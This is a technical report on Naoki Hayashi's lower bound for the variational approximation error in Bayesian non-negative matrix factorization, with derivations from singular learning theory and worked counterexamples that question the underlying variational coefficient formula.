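# Naoki Hayashi's analysis of variational approximation error in non-negative matrix factorization

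## Bayesian matrix factorization and the cost of approximating it

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. A Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to every possible pair of small tables, but the exact probabilities take long to compute, so many analysts use a faster approximation called variational inference. Hayashi (2020) proved a lower bound on its error in *Variational Approximation Error in Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of observed tables, so by this measure more data makes the approximation worse.

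Naoki Hayashi posted the paper in 2018 and published it in the journal Neural Networks in 2020. At the time, Hayashi worked at the Tokyo company NTT DATA Mathematical Systems and studied at Tokyo Institute of Technology under Sumio Watanabe, who founded the branch of statistics that the proof relies on. Hayashi now works at Toyota Central R&D Labs, according to Kyushu University's *Singular Learning Theory and Related Topics* (2026), a notice for a workshop Hayashi led in November 2026.

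### The model

A shop's purchase log can be written as a matrix with a row for each customer, a column for each product, and a count in each cell. *Statistical Learning Theory of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and Multiple Data Analysis* (Kohjima, 2019) describes how NMF can extract from such a log a buying pattern, such as that of the "chocolate and coffee lover", and the degree to which each customer follows it. Suppose there are two patterns, one of 2 chocolates and 3 coffees a month, and the other of 1 coffee, 4 bags of rice and 2 boxes of eggs. Three customers mix them as follows.

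| Customer | Weight on pattern 1 | Weight on pattern 2 | Chocolate | Coffee | Rice | Eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The weights form a matrix U with one column per pattern, the patterns form a matrix V with one row per pattern, and the purchases on the right are the product UV. In general, the data matrix is M by N, U is M by H and V is H by N, where H is the number of components the analyst allows. With 1,000 customers, 200 products and two components, U and V use 2,400 numbers to approximate the 200,000 entries in the data matrix. Because no entry in U or V is negative, patterns never cancel each other, which makes them easy to interpret.

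The smallest number of components that reproduces a matrix exactly in this way is its non-negative rank. This report writes H0 for the non-negative rank of the true matrix behind the data and r for its ordinary rank, which allows negative entries in the factors. H0 is never below r and can exceed it. For example, the four-by-four matrix with rows 1100, 1010, 0101 and 0011 has an H0 of 4, but its first and last rows have the same sum as its middle two, so r is 3. H0 is 4 because the ones at (row, column) positions (1,1), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,4) each need a separate component. A non-negative component that contributed to any two of them would also put a positive amount into a cell that has to be zero, and no other component could subtract it.

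Real counts scatter around their averages. Cemgil (2008), in *Bayesian Inference for Nonnegative Matrix Factorisation Models*, accordingly treats each count x_ij as an independent draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the matching entry of UV. With μ_ij = Σ_k u_ik v_kj,

p(x_ij | U, V) = μ_ij^(x_ij) · e^(−μ_ij) / x_ij!

A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a distribution over U and V before any data arrive. Cemgil chose gamma distributions, mainly because they combine conveniently with Poisson counts. For each entry of U the density is

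p(u_ik) = θ_U^(φ_U) / Γ(φ_U) · u_ik^(φ_U − 1) · e^(−θ_U u_ik)

and the entries of V have the same form with φ_V and θ_V. Here Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. (Hayashi's 2020 text has Γ(θ_U) in the denominator, a misprint; Hayashi, Maeda and Esaki (2026), in *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference*, give the right constant.)

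The shape parameters φ_U and φ_V control how strongly the prior favours sparse factors. Below 1, the prior density is infinite at zero, and most entries are tiny, with a few large ones. Above 1, the density vanishes at zero, and the entries tend to be similar in size. Cemgil tried four combinations of the two parameters on a set of face photographs. The combination that favoured sparse components but not sparse weights produced components that looked like eyebrows and lips, and it scored best on the variational objective.

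Textbook NMF factorizes one matrix, while the theory here concerns n matrices, such as monthly purchase logs, all generated from the same U and V. Hayashi and Watanabe (2016), in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, justify this by pointing out that such tables often arrive daily, monthly or from different places. Using many matrices also makes the factorization an ordinary statistical inference problem, in which the sample size n can grow while M, N and H stay fixed. In the purchase example, this assumes that customers' habits do not change from month to month.

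### Why the usual theory fails

Doubling the first column of U in the example and halving the first row of V leaves every entry of UV unchanged. More generally, multiplying a column of U by any positive number c and dividing the matching row of V by c does not change the distribution of the data, so no amount of data can single out one pair (U, V).

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the likelihood comes to look like a normal curve around the best parameter. Models that don't meet both conditions are called singular. They include NMF, neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models.

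The scaling freedom alone would be harmless, since an analyst could remove it by requiring each row of V to sum to one, but a surplus component causes a more serious problem. If H is larger than H0, the truth can be matched by setting a whole column of U to zero, and the corresponding row of V can then take any non-negative values. If the row is set to zero instead, the column can take any non-negative values. The parameters that fit the truth exactly therefore form several surfaces that intersect, and no normal distribution describes the posterior (the distribution over parameters given the data) well near an intersection.

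### Two ways to compute the posterior

Let w stand for all the unknowns, π(w) for the prior, X^n for the n observed matrices and P(X^n | w) for their probability given w. The posterior is

ψ(w) = P(X^n | w) π(w) / Z_n

where Z_n, the integral of P(X^n | w) π(w) over all w, makes the probabilities sum to one. Z_n is also the probability that the model and prior together give to the data. The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, and lower is better. Analysts compare free energies to choose among models, for instance to decide how many components to allow, so an error in the free energy can lead to the wrong H.

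The integral for Z_n has no closed form. Cemgil gave two algorithms for approximating it, and both start by treating each count as a sum of hidden counts, one per component. Customer C's seven coffees, for example, would split on average into six from the first pattern and one from the second.

The Gibbs sampler first splits every observed count randomly among the components, with probabilities proportional to u_ik v_kj. Given the split, it draws each u_ik from a gamma distribution whose shape is φ_U plus all the hidden counts credited to customer i and component k, and whose rate is θ_U + n Σ_j v_kj. It then draws V the same way and repeats the cycle. After enough cycles, the draws follow the exact posterior, although Cemgil warns that it is very hard to judge how fast the sampler converges.

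Variational inference approximates the posterior by a product of independent distributions instead of sampling from it. This mean-field approximation has one distribution for U, one for V and one for the hidden counts. The updates are much like the Gibbs sampler's, but each uses averages under the other two distributions in place of random values. Each update improves the objective or leaves it unchanged, and the procedure stops at a local optimum that depends on the starting point. In Cemgil's implementation, variational inference ran about 13 times faster than Gibbs sampling, whose main bottleneck was the random splitting of counts.

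The approximation is faster because it treats U and V as independent, but in the true posterior they are dependent. The data determine only their product, so a large column of U goes with a small row of V, and the probability lies along a curved ridge. A product of independent distributions cannot follow that ridge and covers only a short stretch of it. Hayashi likewise notes that variational posteriors tend to concentrate on a fraction of the true one.

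Cemgil nonetheless found the approximation reasonable. On an artificial 16-by-10 table with five true components, the variational estimate of log Z_n agreed well with one computed from Gibbs samples, for models with one to ten components. Because the experiment used a single table, it cannot show how the error behaves as n increases, which is the question Hayashi took up.

### The approximation gap

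The error has an exact expression. Let g be any trial distribution over w. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from g to the posterior measures how badly the two disagree; it is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. By definition,

KL(g‖ψ) = ∫ g(w) log ( g(w) / ψ(w) ) dw

Substituting the formula for the posterior gives

KL(g‖ψ) = ∫ g(w) log ( g(w) Z_n / (P(X^n | w) π(w)) ) dw

Z_n does not depend on w, and g integrates to one, so log Z_n comes out of the integral:

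KL(g‖ψ) = ∫ g(w) log ( g(w) / (P(X^n | w) π(w)) ) dw + log Z_n

Call the remaining integral J(g). It contains only known functions, so a computer can minimize it without ever knowing Z_n. And since log Z_n = −F_n,

KL(g‖ψ) = J(g) − F_n

The variational free energy, F̄_n, is the smallest value of J(g) among the product distributions that the mean-field method allows. If ψ_vb is the distribution that attains it, then

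F̄_n − F_n = KL(ψ_vb‖ψ) ≥ 0

This difference is the approximation gap. The algorithm may stop at a local optimum above F̄_n, which makes its actual shortfall larger than the gap, so a lower bound on the gap is also a lower bound on the shortfall of any run.

In the algorithm for NMF, w includes the hidden counts as well as U and V, and the gap is the divergence over all three. The divergence over U and V alone cannot be larger and may be smaller, so a lower bound on the gap is not necessarily a lower bound on the divergence over U and V.

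### The learning coefficient

For large n, Watanabe's theory gives the free energy of singular and regular models alike:

F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

S_n is the average of −log q(X_i) over the observed matrices, where q is their true distribution. This term would remain even if q were known. O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. λ is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold, and m is its multiplicity. The Kullback-Leibler divergence G_n from the true distribution to the exact Bayesian predictive distribution for a new matrix has expected value λ/n to leading order. These formulas assume that the model matches the true distribution exactly for some parameter value.

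Both numbers come from the function K(w), the divergence from the true distribution to the model at w, which is zero exactly where the model is right. The zeta function of the problem is

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z π(w) dw

The integral converges when the real part of z is positive. It extends to the whole complex plane except for poles, points where it becomes infinite, all at negative rational numbers. The pole nearest zero is at −λ, and m is its order.

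Simple cases show what this measures. With one parameter w, uniform between 0 and 1, and K(w) = w²,

ζ(z) = ∫ w^(2z) dw = 1 / (2z + 1)

so the pole is at −1/2, λ is 1/2 and m is 1. With two such parameters and K(a, b) = a²b², the integral splits into two identical factors:

ζ(z) = 1 / (2z + 1)²

The pole is in the same place but now has order two, so λ is still 1/2 and m is 2. A regular model with two parameters behaves like K(a, b) = a² + b², and its λ is 1. So the second parameter in a²b² adds nothing to the log n term. The zeros of a²b² are two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0, much like the crossing that a surplus NMF component creates.

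Hayashi (2021), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Parameter-Restricted Singular Models*, relates λ to the share of prior probability on parameters with K(w) below a small threshold t. After n observations, the parameters that remain plausible are roughly those with K(w) below 1/n. When K(w) = w², their share is n^(−1/2). When K(w) = a²b², their share is the area of the part of the unit square where ab is less than n^(−1/2), which is n^(−1/2) (1 + ½ log n). The negative logarithm of that area is ½ log n − log log n plus a bounded remainder, matching the expansion for λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

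The prior can also move the pole. If a has a density proportional to a^(φ − 1) near zero, as it does under a gamma prior, its factor in the integral becomes proportional to 1/(2z + φ) and the pole shifts to −φ/2. A small shape parameter φ concentrates probability near the crossing and lowers λ, and a large one does the opposite. Because λ can depend on φ in this way, gamma priors needed a separate analysis.

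For a regular model with d parameters, K is close to a sum of d squares, so λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion. For a singular model whose prior is positive and finite at the true parameters, λ is at most d/2 and often much smaller. In NMF, d = H(M + N).

The variational free energy has an expansion of the same kind, nS_n + λ_vb log n + O_p(1), with a variational coefficient λ_vb in place of λ. (It does not control prediction in the way λ does: Hayashi points out that the prediction error of the variational method is not λ_vb/n.) Subtracting one expansion from the other removes nS_n and leaves

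F̄_n − F_n = (λ_vb − λ) log n + (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

Since m is at least 1, the log log n term cannot narrow the gap. The gap's growth therefore depends on two coefficients, λ_vb and λ. Kohjima and Watanabe had already found λ_vb exactly. An upper bound on λ is enough to give a lower bound on the gap, because a smaller λ makes the gap larger.

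## Two results of 2017: an exact variational coefficient and a bound on the Bayesian one

In 2017, Masahiro Kohjima and Sumio Watanabe presented a formula for λ_vb at ICANN, a neural network conference. Kohjima reprints the paper in the thesis. Hayashi and Watanabe published two upper bounds on λ the same year. Hayashi's later bound on the approximation gap subtracts one result from the other, so it depends on both being correct. Kohjima and Watanabe meant their formula to be exact, but it is too high when the model has surplus components, as a short calculation below shows.

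### The variational coefficient

For the Poisson model with gamma priors, and with at least as many components as the truth needs (H ≥ H0), Kohjima and Watanabe's theorem gives

λ_vb = (H − H0)(Mφ_U + Nφ_V) + H0(M + N)/2, if Mφ_U + Nφ_V < (M + N)/2

λ_vb = H(M + N)/2, otherwise.

The formula contains the shape parameters of the gamma priors but not their rates, which affect only the bounded remainder.

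The derivation starts from the variational posterior, which gives each entry of U and V its own gamma distribution. The distribution of u_ik has shape φ_U plus its hidden counts and rate θ_U + n Σ_j v̄_kj, where v̄_kj is the mean of v_kj. These updates match those of the Gibbs sampler, but with averages in place of random draws. In an active component, one that keeps receiving counts, the shape and rate both grow in proportion to n. The mean of u_ik therefore stabilizes while its standard deviation shrinks like n^(−1/2), as in a regular model, and the entry adds ½ log n to the variational free energy.

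In a component that receives no counts, however, the shape stays at φ_U. If the rate still grows like n, u_ik ends up within about 1/n of zero. The gamma prior gives that neighbourhood a probability proportional to n^(−φ_U), so the entry adds φ_U log n. By the same reasoning, an entry of V adds ½ log n in an active component and φ_V log n in an inactive one.

Let R̂ be the number of active components. Adding up the M + N entries of each component gives the total coefficient of log n:

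Λ(R̂) = (H − R̂)(Mφ_U + Nφ_V) + R̂(M + N)/2

R̂ cannot be below H0, because the model would then misfit the true matrix and incur a penalty proportional to n. From H0 upward the fit hardly changes, because every such model can reproduce the true matrix. None can fit the data better than a model with a free mean for every cell, and that model's advantage over the true matrix stays bounded as n grows.

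The best R̂ therefore depends only on Λ, which is linear in R̂ and so has its minimum at one end of the range. If Mφ_U + Nφ_V is below (M + N)/2, each extra active component increases Λ, and the optimum is R̂ = H0. If it is above, each extra component decreases Λ, and the optimum is R̂ = H. Substituting these values into Λ gives the two branches of the theorem.

Kohjima and Watanabe call the jump from H0 to H a phase transition and the boundary Mφ_U + Nφ_V = (M + N)/2 the critical line. The two branches agree on the line, so λ_vb is continuous there. Above the line it equals d/2, the penalty for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

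### What the approximation leaves out

The coefficient is specific to the approximation in Cemgil's algorithm. Kohjima and Watanabe extend that algorithm from a single matrix to n matrices and keep its assumption that U, V and the hidden counts are independent of one another.

In the exact posterior, the probabilities for splitting a count vary with U and V. Because of the last part of this assumption, the variational method replaces them with one fixed set, proportional to exp(E[log u_ik] + E[log v_kj]), where E is the average under the approximate distributions of U and V. Summing out the hidden counts and making only U and V independent would give the same or a lower variational free energy.

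### Choosing the shape parameters

The critical line depends on the size of the matrix, so it is easy to cross by accident. Kohjima gives the example φ_U = 0.2 and φ_V = 0.6. For a 5-by-5 matrix, Mφ_U + Nφ_V is 4, below the threshold of 5, and surplus components should vanish. For a 5-by-20 matrix, the sum is 13, above the threshold of 12.5, and the same priors should keep every component active.

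Kohjima and Watanabe recommend keeping both shape parameters below 0.5 to make surplus components vanish. Then Mφ_U < M/2 and Nφ_V < N/2, so their sum is below (M + N)/2 for any M and N. For clustering, where each row of U should indicate one cluster, they add the condition φ_U < φ_V, which makes U the sparser factor.

### The experiment

Kohjima and Watanabe checked the theorem on matrices with 5 rows and 5, 10 or 20 columns. In the 5-by-5 case, three rows of the true matrix were 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and the other two were 1, 1, 1, 2, 3; the wider matrices repeated these patterns. All the true matrices had non-negative rank 2. They generated Poisson data, ran the variational algorithm from 2,000 random starts with at most 1,000 iterations each, and subtracted nS_n from the variational free energy. The remainder should rise linearly with log n, with slope λ_vb. The fitted slopes nearly matched the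 theoretical ones for all three widths, in models with various numbers of components.

All the prior settings in the test were 1.0, so Mφ_U + Nφ_V was M + N, twice the threshold. The test therefore did not cover the branch for sparse priors, on which the practical advice is based.

### Surplus components can cost less

The proof has a weak step in its treatment of inactive components. Kohjima and Watanabe let the rate θ_U + n Σ_j v̄_kj grow like n, which requires Σ_j v̄_kj to stay bounded away from zero. But they define a component as inactive when its entries in both U and V tend to zero. If v̄_kj shrinks like 1/n, the rate for u_ik stays bounded, and u_ik adds nothing to the coefficient of log n.

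A trial distribution confirms that the saving is real. For a surplus component k, leave the column of U at its prior, give each v_kj a gamma distribution with shape φ_V and rate n, and set the component's hidden counts to zero. The column of U then costs nothing. Each v_kj has a divergence from its prior of φ_V log n plus a bounded amount. The only other cost comes from the counts that the component wrongly predicts, whose expected number over all n matrices is n (Σ_i ū_ik)(Σ_j v̄_kj), where ū_ik is the mean of u_ik. This stays bounded because v̄_kj is φ_V/n. The component therefore costs Nφ_V log n, or Mφ_U log n with the roles of U and V exchanged. The variational free energy is a minimum over all product distributions, so

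λ_vb ≤ (H − H0) min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) + H0(M + N)/2

For a 5-by-5 matrix with both shape parameters at 0.25, a surplus component contributes at most 1.25 log n, but the theorem gives 2.5 log n. The theorem can also fail above the critical line. In the 5-by-20 experiment, it gives 12.5 log n per surplus component, while the trial distribution achieves 5 log n. The matching slopes do not confirm the theorem, because they depend on where the runs stopped, and a run can reach its iteration limit before a surplus component has disappeared.

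When H = H0, there are no surplus components, so this objection does not apply. But if φ_U is below ½ and the true matrix has an exact factorization with zeros in U, each zero contributes φ_U log n instead of ½ log n, and the coefficient can still be lower than the theorem's.

The theorem's value is thus an upper bound on the true coefficient, and the advice on shape parameters still holds, because removing a surplus component adds less to the variational free energy than Kohjima and Watanabe thought. A lower bound on the approximation gap is less secure, because the gap grows with λ_vb − λ, and a λ_vb that is too high can make the bound too high.

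### Two upper bounds on the Bayesian coefficient

Hayashi and Watanabe worked on λ for priors whose density is positive and bounded, including at zero. Their first bound, in the paper that Hayashi and Watanabe had posted in 2016, is

λ ≤ [(H − H0) min(M, N) + H0(M + N − 1)] / 2

The derivation of the Bayesian bound starts by replacing the divergence K(w) with the squared error ‖UV − U0V0‖², the sum of squared differences between the model's matrix UV and the true matrix U0V0. For Poisson data with true mean a and model mean b, the divergence is a log(a/b) − a + b. When a is positive, this lies between two constant multiples of (a − b)² over the relevant range, and constant multiples do not change λ. When a is zero, the divergence is b, and this relation no longer holds. The results therefore assume that the true factors have strictly positive entries, which excludes the purchase table because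 it has zero cells.

The next step bounds the squared error, up to a constant factor, by a sum with one term for each true component and one for each surplus component. If one function is at least as large as another everywhere, no more parameters fall below any given threshold, so its λ is at least as large. The λ of the sum is easy to compute because its terms share no variables.

A true component contributes (M + N − 1)/2. It has M + N entries but one fewer degree of freedom, because multiplying its column by a positive factor and dividing its row by the same factor leaves their product unchanged. A surplus component contributes min(M, N)/2, because the way to remove it that fixes the fewest entries is to set the shorter of its column and row to zero.

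Hayashi and Watanabe proved that the bound is exact when H = H0 = 1, and also when the true matrix is zero, if squared error measures the fit. With several true components, the split makes the bound inexact because errors in one component can offset errors in another.

The second bound, which Hayashi and Watanabe presented at an IEEE symposium in November 2017, recovers part of that loss by treating true components in pairs. Hayashi and colleagues restate it as

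λ ≤ [(H − H0) min(M, N) + H0(M + N − 2) + δ] / 2

where δ is 1 if H0 is odd and 0 if it is even. Hayashi gives a proof in the thesis. Two components have 2(M + N) entries. Multiplying their columns by an invertible 2-by-2 matrix P and their rows by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, and if P is close enough to the identity all the entries stay positive. P has four free numbers, so the pair contributes [2(M + N) − 4]/2, or M + N − 2. An odd H0 leaves one component unpaired, which accounts for δ. The second bound improves on the first by (H0 − δ)/2 and is exact for H = H0 = 2 as well.

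### The value without the constraint

To judge how tight these bounds are, Hayashi and Watanabe compared them with ordinary matrix factorization, where entries may be negative. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe had found the learning coefficient of that model in 2005, under the name reduced rank regression. Their formula has several cases. The one that matters for the later simulation applies when M + r ≤ N + H, N + r ≤ M + H and H + r ≤ M + N:

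λ_MF = [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)² + ε] / 8

If M + N + H + r is odd, ε is 1 and the multiplicity m is 2. If the sum is even, ε is 0 and m is 1. For M = N = 4, H = 2 and r = 1, the sum is 11, so λ_MF is (48 − 0 − 9 + 1)/8 = 5 and m is 2.

λ_MF is also a lower bound on λ when the prior for NMF is bounded. Hayashi proves this by regarding that prior as a prior on all real matrices that happens to be zero wherever an entry is negative. A bounded density of this kind is nowhere larger than some constant times an ordinary positive prior on the unconstrained parameters. The prior probability close to the truth is then at most that constant times its unconstrained counterpart, and a smaller share near the truth means a λ that is equal or larger. No such constant exists for a gamma prior with a shape parameter below 1, whose density is unbounded.

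For 5-by-5 matrices with H = H0 = r and a positive bounded prior, the values compare as follows.

| Components | First bound | Second bound | Unconstrained value λ_MF | Regular model, d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 20.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

With one or two components, the second bound equals the lower bound. With five, the second bound is 8 above the lower bound and closer to the regular model's value.

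Simulations suggested that λ lay at the low end of the range. In *Experimental Analysis of Real Log Canonical Threshold in Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Hayashi and Watanabe (2017) estimated λ by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The estimates agreed with the exact values where these were known. Elsewhere they matched λ_MF when the true matrix's rank equalled its non-negative rank, and exceeded it when the two ranks differed.

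In the paper with the second bound, Hayashi and Watanabe conjectured from this pattern that λ equals λ_MF when H0 = r and is strictly larger when H0 > r. The first half needs an exception for a true matrix of zeros, where H0 and r are both 0. For a 2-by-2 matrix of zeros and H = 2, their own exact result gives λ = 2, while λ_MF is 3/2. The values differ because positive and negative entries can cancel in the unconstrained model, while in NMF every component must vanish separately. Hayashi and two colleagues settled part of the conjecture in 2026.

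### The missing case

By the end of 2017, λ_vb had a formula under gamma priors, and λ had bounds under positive bounded priors. The two sets of assumptions overlap only when both shape parameters are 1, where the gamma density is positive and finite at zero. At that setting Mφ_U + Nφ_V is always above the critical line, so the comparison did not cover the sparse priors that Kohjima and Watanabe recommend. Comparing the variational method with exact Bayesian inference at any other setting required a bound on λ for gamma priors.

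## The theorem of 2018 to 2020: a lower bound on the approximation gap

Hayashi supplied the missing bound on λ in a preprint, *Variational Approximation Error in Bayesian Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018), and subtracted it from Kohjima and Watanabe's λ_vb. Two months later, Hayashi presented the comparison in a poster, *Variational Approximation Accuracy in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2018).

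For gamma priors, H ≥ H0 and strictly positive true factors, the bound is

λ ≤ [(H − H0) min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) + H0(M + N − 1)] / 2

When both shape parameters are 1, this is Hayashi and Watanabe's first bound. Other values change only the cost of the surplus components.

### Proof of the bound on λ

As in the earlier bounds, a larger function has an equal or larger λ, and constant factors don't change λ. If K is a sum f(a) + g(b) over independent variables a and b, its λ is the sum of the coefficients for f and g. This follows from how the share of the prior on parameters with K(w) below a small threshold t shrinks, which is like t^λ, apart from powers of log t. K is below t only if f and g both are, and it is below t whenever both are below t/2. The share for K is therefore the product of the shares for f and g, up to a constant factor, so the exponents add.

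Write u_k for column k of U and v_k for row k of V, with a superscript 0 for the true factors. Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², the squared error satisfies

‖UV − U0V0‖² ≤ 2‖Σ_(k≤H0) (u_k v_k − u_k⁰ v_k⁰)‖² + 2‖Σ_(k>H0) u_k v_k‖²

A similar inequality splits the first sum into one squared error per true component, at the cost of a factor H0.

Each true component contributes (M + N − 1)/2. In a matrix w formed from one column and one row, the first row and first column determine every other entry, because w_ij = w_i1 w_1j / w_11. Hayashi and Watanabe proved by induction over the rows and columns that if those M + N − 1 entries are close to their true values, all the others are too, up to a constant factor. The errors in those entries can serve as coordinates, along with one leftover coordinate that does not affect the fit. The squared error behaves like a sum of M + N − 1 squares, each of which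 contributes ½. The gamma prior does not change this contribution, because its density is positive and finite near strictly positive entries.

The surplus part, ‖Σ_(k>H0) u_k v_k‖², is where the prior matters. No entry is negative, so the square of each sum is at least the sum of the squares and at most H − H0 times as large. Up to constant factors, the surplus part is therefore

Σ_(k>H0) (Σ_i u_ik²)(Σ_j v_kj²)

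Its terms share no variables, so one component can stand for all of them, and the index k can go. Near zero, the gamma density of u_i is proportional to u_i^(φ_U − 1). The exponential factor stays between two positive constants on any bounded region and cannot move the leading pole. The zeta function then splits into an integral over the column and one over the row. The integral over the column is

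∫ (Σ_i u_i²)^z Π_i u_i^(φ_U − 1) du_1 … du_M

Where u_1 is the largest entry, Hayashi substitutes u_i = u_1 s_i for every other i, a step that algebraic geometers call a blow-up. The sum of squares becomes u_1² (1 + Σ s_i²). The prior contributes u_1^(M(φ_U − 1)) and the change of variables contributes u_1^(M − 1). Collecting the powers of u_1 gives

∫ u_1^(2z + Mφ_U − 1) du_1 = b^(2z + Mφ_U) / (2z + Mφ_U)

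for an integral from 0 to b. The remaining integral over the s_i is finite and positive at the pole, which lies at z = −Mφ_U/2. The regions where another entry is largest give the same pole by symmetry, and the row gives one at −Nφ_V/2. The pole nearer zero determines λ, so a surplus component contributes min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V)/2. Adding the H − H0 surplus components to the H0 true ones completes the proof.

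Watanabe's theory assumes a bounded parameter set, but gamma distributions extend to infinity, so Hayashi restricts the prior to a bounded set. Discarding parameters can only reduce Z_n and so increase F_n, so an upper bound on the restricted free energy also holds for the original.

### The gap bound

Subtracting the bound on λ from Kohjima and Watanabe's λ_vb gives

F̄_n − F_n ≥ c log n + O_p(1)

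where

c = [(H − H0)(Mφ_U + Nφ_V + max(Mφ_U, Nφ_V)) + H0] / 2, if Mφ_U + Nφ_V < (M + N)/2

c = [(H − H0)(M + N − min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V)) + H0] / 2, otherwise.

For 4-by-4 matrices with H = 2, H0 = 1 and both shape parameters at 0.25, Mφ_U + Nφ_V is 2, below the threshold of 4. Kohjima and Watanabe's formula gives λ_vb = 2 + 4 = 6, and Hayashi's bound gives λ ≤ (1 + 7)/2 = 4. The gap should be at least 2 log n, apart from the bounded remainder. At n = 1,000 that is about 13.8 nats (units of natural logarithm), or a factor of a million in the estimate of Z_n.

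But the value of 6 is too high, because the trial distribution for surplus components in the previous section achieves 5. Since λ is near 3.7 in Hayashi's simulation, the gap probably grows no faster than about 1.3 log n.

The theorem can fail, and showing this requires no simulation. One counterexample has 5-by-20 matrices, both shape parameters equal to 1, H = 2 and H0 = r = 1.

- Kohjima and Watanabe's formula gives λ_vb = 25 and Hayashi's bound gives λ ≤ 14.5, so c is 10.5.
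- The trial distribution shows that λ_vb is at most 5 + 12.5 = 17.5.
- The prior is bounded, so λ is at least λ_MF. When N + r > M + H, as here, λ_MF is (HM − Hr + Nr)/2, which is 14.

The coefficient of log n in the gap is therefore at most 3.5, a third of what the theorem requires. Hayashi's bound on λ is correct, and the error comes entirely from the formula for λ_vb.

A corrected theorem might look like this. Suppose that min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) is below (M + N)/2 and that no product distribution improves on the trial distribution's coefficient. Then c becomes

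[(H − H0) min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V) + H0] / 2

This is 1 in the 4-by-4 example and 3 in the 5-by-20 one. The gap would still grow with log n, but proving that requires a lower bound on λ_vb. The proof is hard when the true matrix has an exact factorization with zeros, because those zeros can lower λ_vb further.

### Why one component already costs ½ log n

When H = H0 = 1, the model has no surplus components, and both coefficients are exact if the true matrix is strictly positive. Then λ_vb = (M + N)/2 and λ = (M + N − 1)/2, so the gap is ½ log n plus a bounded remainder for any shape parameters.

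U is now a single column u and V a single row v. The posterior's ridge follows the rescaling curve of pairs (pu, v/p) for positive p. As n grows, the ridge becomes thinner, but its length does not shrink, because only the prior limits p.

Let s be the logarithm of the sum of the entries of u, and t the same for v. In the posterior, s + t has a standard deviation of order n^(−1/2), and s − t has one of order 1. In a product distribution, s and t are independent, so s + t and s − t have the same variance. A wide spread in s + t would cause a misfit proportional to n, so the best product distribution is narrow in both directions and covers a stretch of the ridge about n^(−1/2) long. When one distribution covers only a fraction f of another, the divergence is about −log f, which here is ½ log n. Every true component has its own rescaling curve, which accounts for the term H0/2 in c.

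In the thesis, Hayashi writes the gap as a divergence between distributions of U and V alone, but the λ_vb in the theorem comes from Kohjima's objective, which also includes the hidden counts. So with more than one component, c log n may not be a lower bound on the error for U and V.

### Two critical lines

Hayashi's bound changes slope along the line Mφ_U = Nφ_V. On one side, the most efficient way to remove a surplus component is to set its column to zero, and on the other, its row. Kohjima and Watanabe's critical line is Mφ_U + Nφ_V = (M + N)/2. For square matrices, the two lines are φ_U = φ_V and φ_U + φ_V = 1, which cross at right angles. Hayashi plots them together and takes the difference as evidence that variational and Bayesian inference are not equivalent. Hayashi and colleagues repeated in 2026 that the two methods have different phase-transition structures.

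The proof shows that the bound bends, but λ itself need not bend at the same point. It does when the true matrix is zero and squared error measures the fit, because the bound is then exact. When the true matrix has a component, the bend in λ can be absent.

In the 4-by-4 example with H = 2 and H0 = 1, the fit can be exact even if the surplus component does not vanish. The true component can split into two strictly positive parts whose rows are both proportional to the true row and whose columns, suitably weighted, add up to the true column. Proportionality imposes three conditions on each of the two rows, and matching the column imposes four more, for a total of ten. Near such a split, the prior is positive and finite and the squared error behaves like a sum of ten squares, so the local coefficient is 5. As Hayashi and colleagues note, λ is the smallest local coefficient over all exact fits,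 so it is at most 5 for any shape parameters.

When both shape parameters are at least 1, the prior is bounded and λ is also at least λ_MF, which is 5. λ is therefore exactly 5 throughout that region and has no bend at φ_U = φ_V. The contrast is doubtful on the variational side too, because the coefficient that the trial distribution achieves also bends at Mφ_U = Nφ_V when the shape parameters are small.

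The same example shows why the gap bound is uninformative for large shape parameters. Hayashi's bound on λ keeps rising with min(Mφ_U, Nφ_V), although λ does not. With both shape parameters at 3, the bound is 9.5 and λ_vb is 8 by Kohjima and Watanabe's formula, so c is −1.5. A negative c gives no information, since the gap can never be negative. The trial distribution does not improve on the formula at this setting, and if 8 is correct, the gap grows like 3 log n.

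### Correcting the free energy for model selection

Hayashi proposes using the theorem to choose the number of components. Subtracting c log n from F̄_n should give a better approximation to F_n than F̄_n alone.

One difficulty is that c depends on H0, the number the analyst wants to find. Hayashi suggests considering every H0 from 0 to H, as in the singular Bayesian information criterion, which Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer designed for models whose λ depends on the unknown truth. The choice of H0 makes a large difference to the correction. For 4-by-4 matrices with H = 2 and both shape parameters at 0.25, c is 3, 2 or 1 when H0 is 0, 1 or 2, respectively. At n = 1,000, the correction therefore ranges from 20.7 nats down to 6.9.

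Knowing H0 would not be enough either. Suppose H0 is 1 and the analyst compares H = 1 with H = 2 at the same setting. For H = 1, λ_vb is 4 and c is ½, so the corrected coefficient of log n is 3.5. For H = 2, λ_vb is at most 5 and c is 2, so the corrected coefficient is at most 3. Lower scores are better, so with enough data an analyst using the corrected score would choose H = 2, which has one component too many. If Hayashi's simulation is right, the exact free energy is lower for H = 1, because its coefficient is 3.5 for H = 1 and about 3.7 for H = 2.

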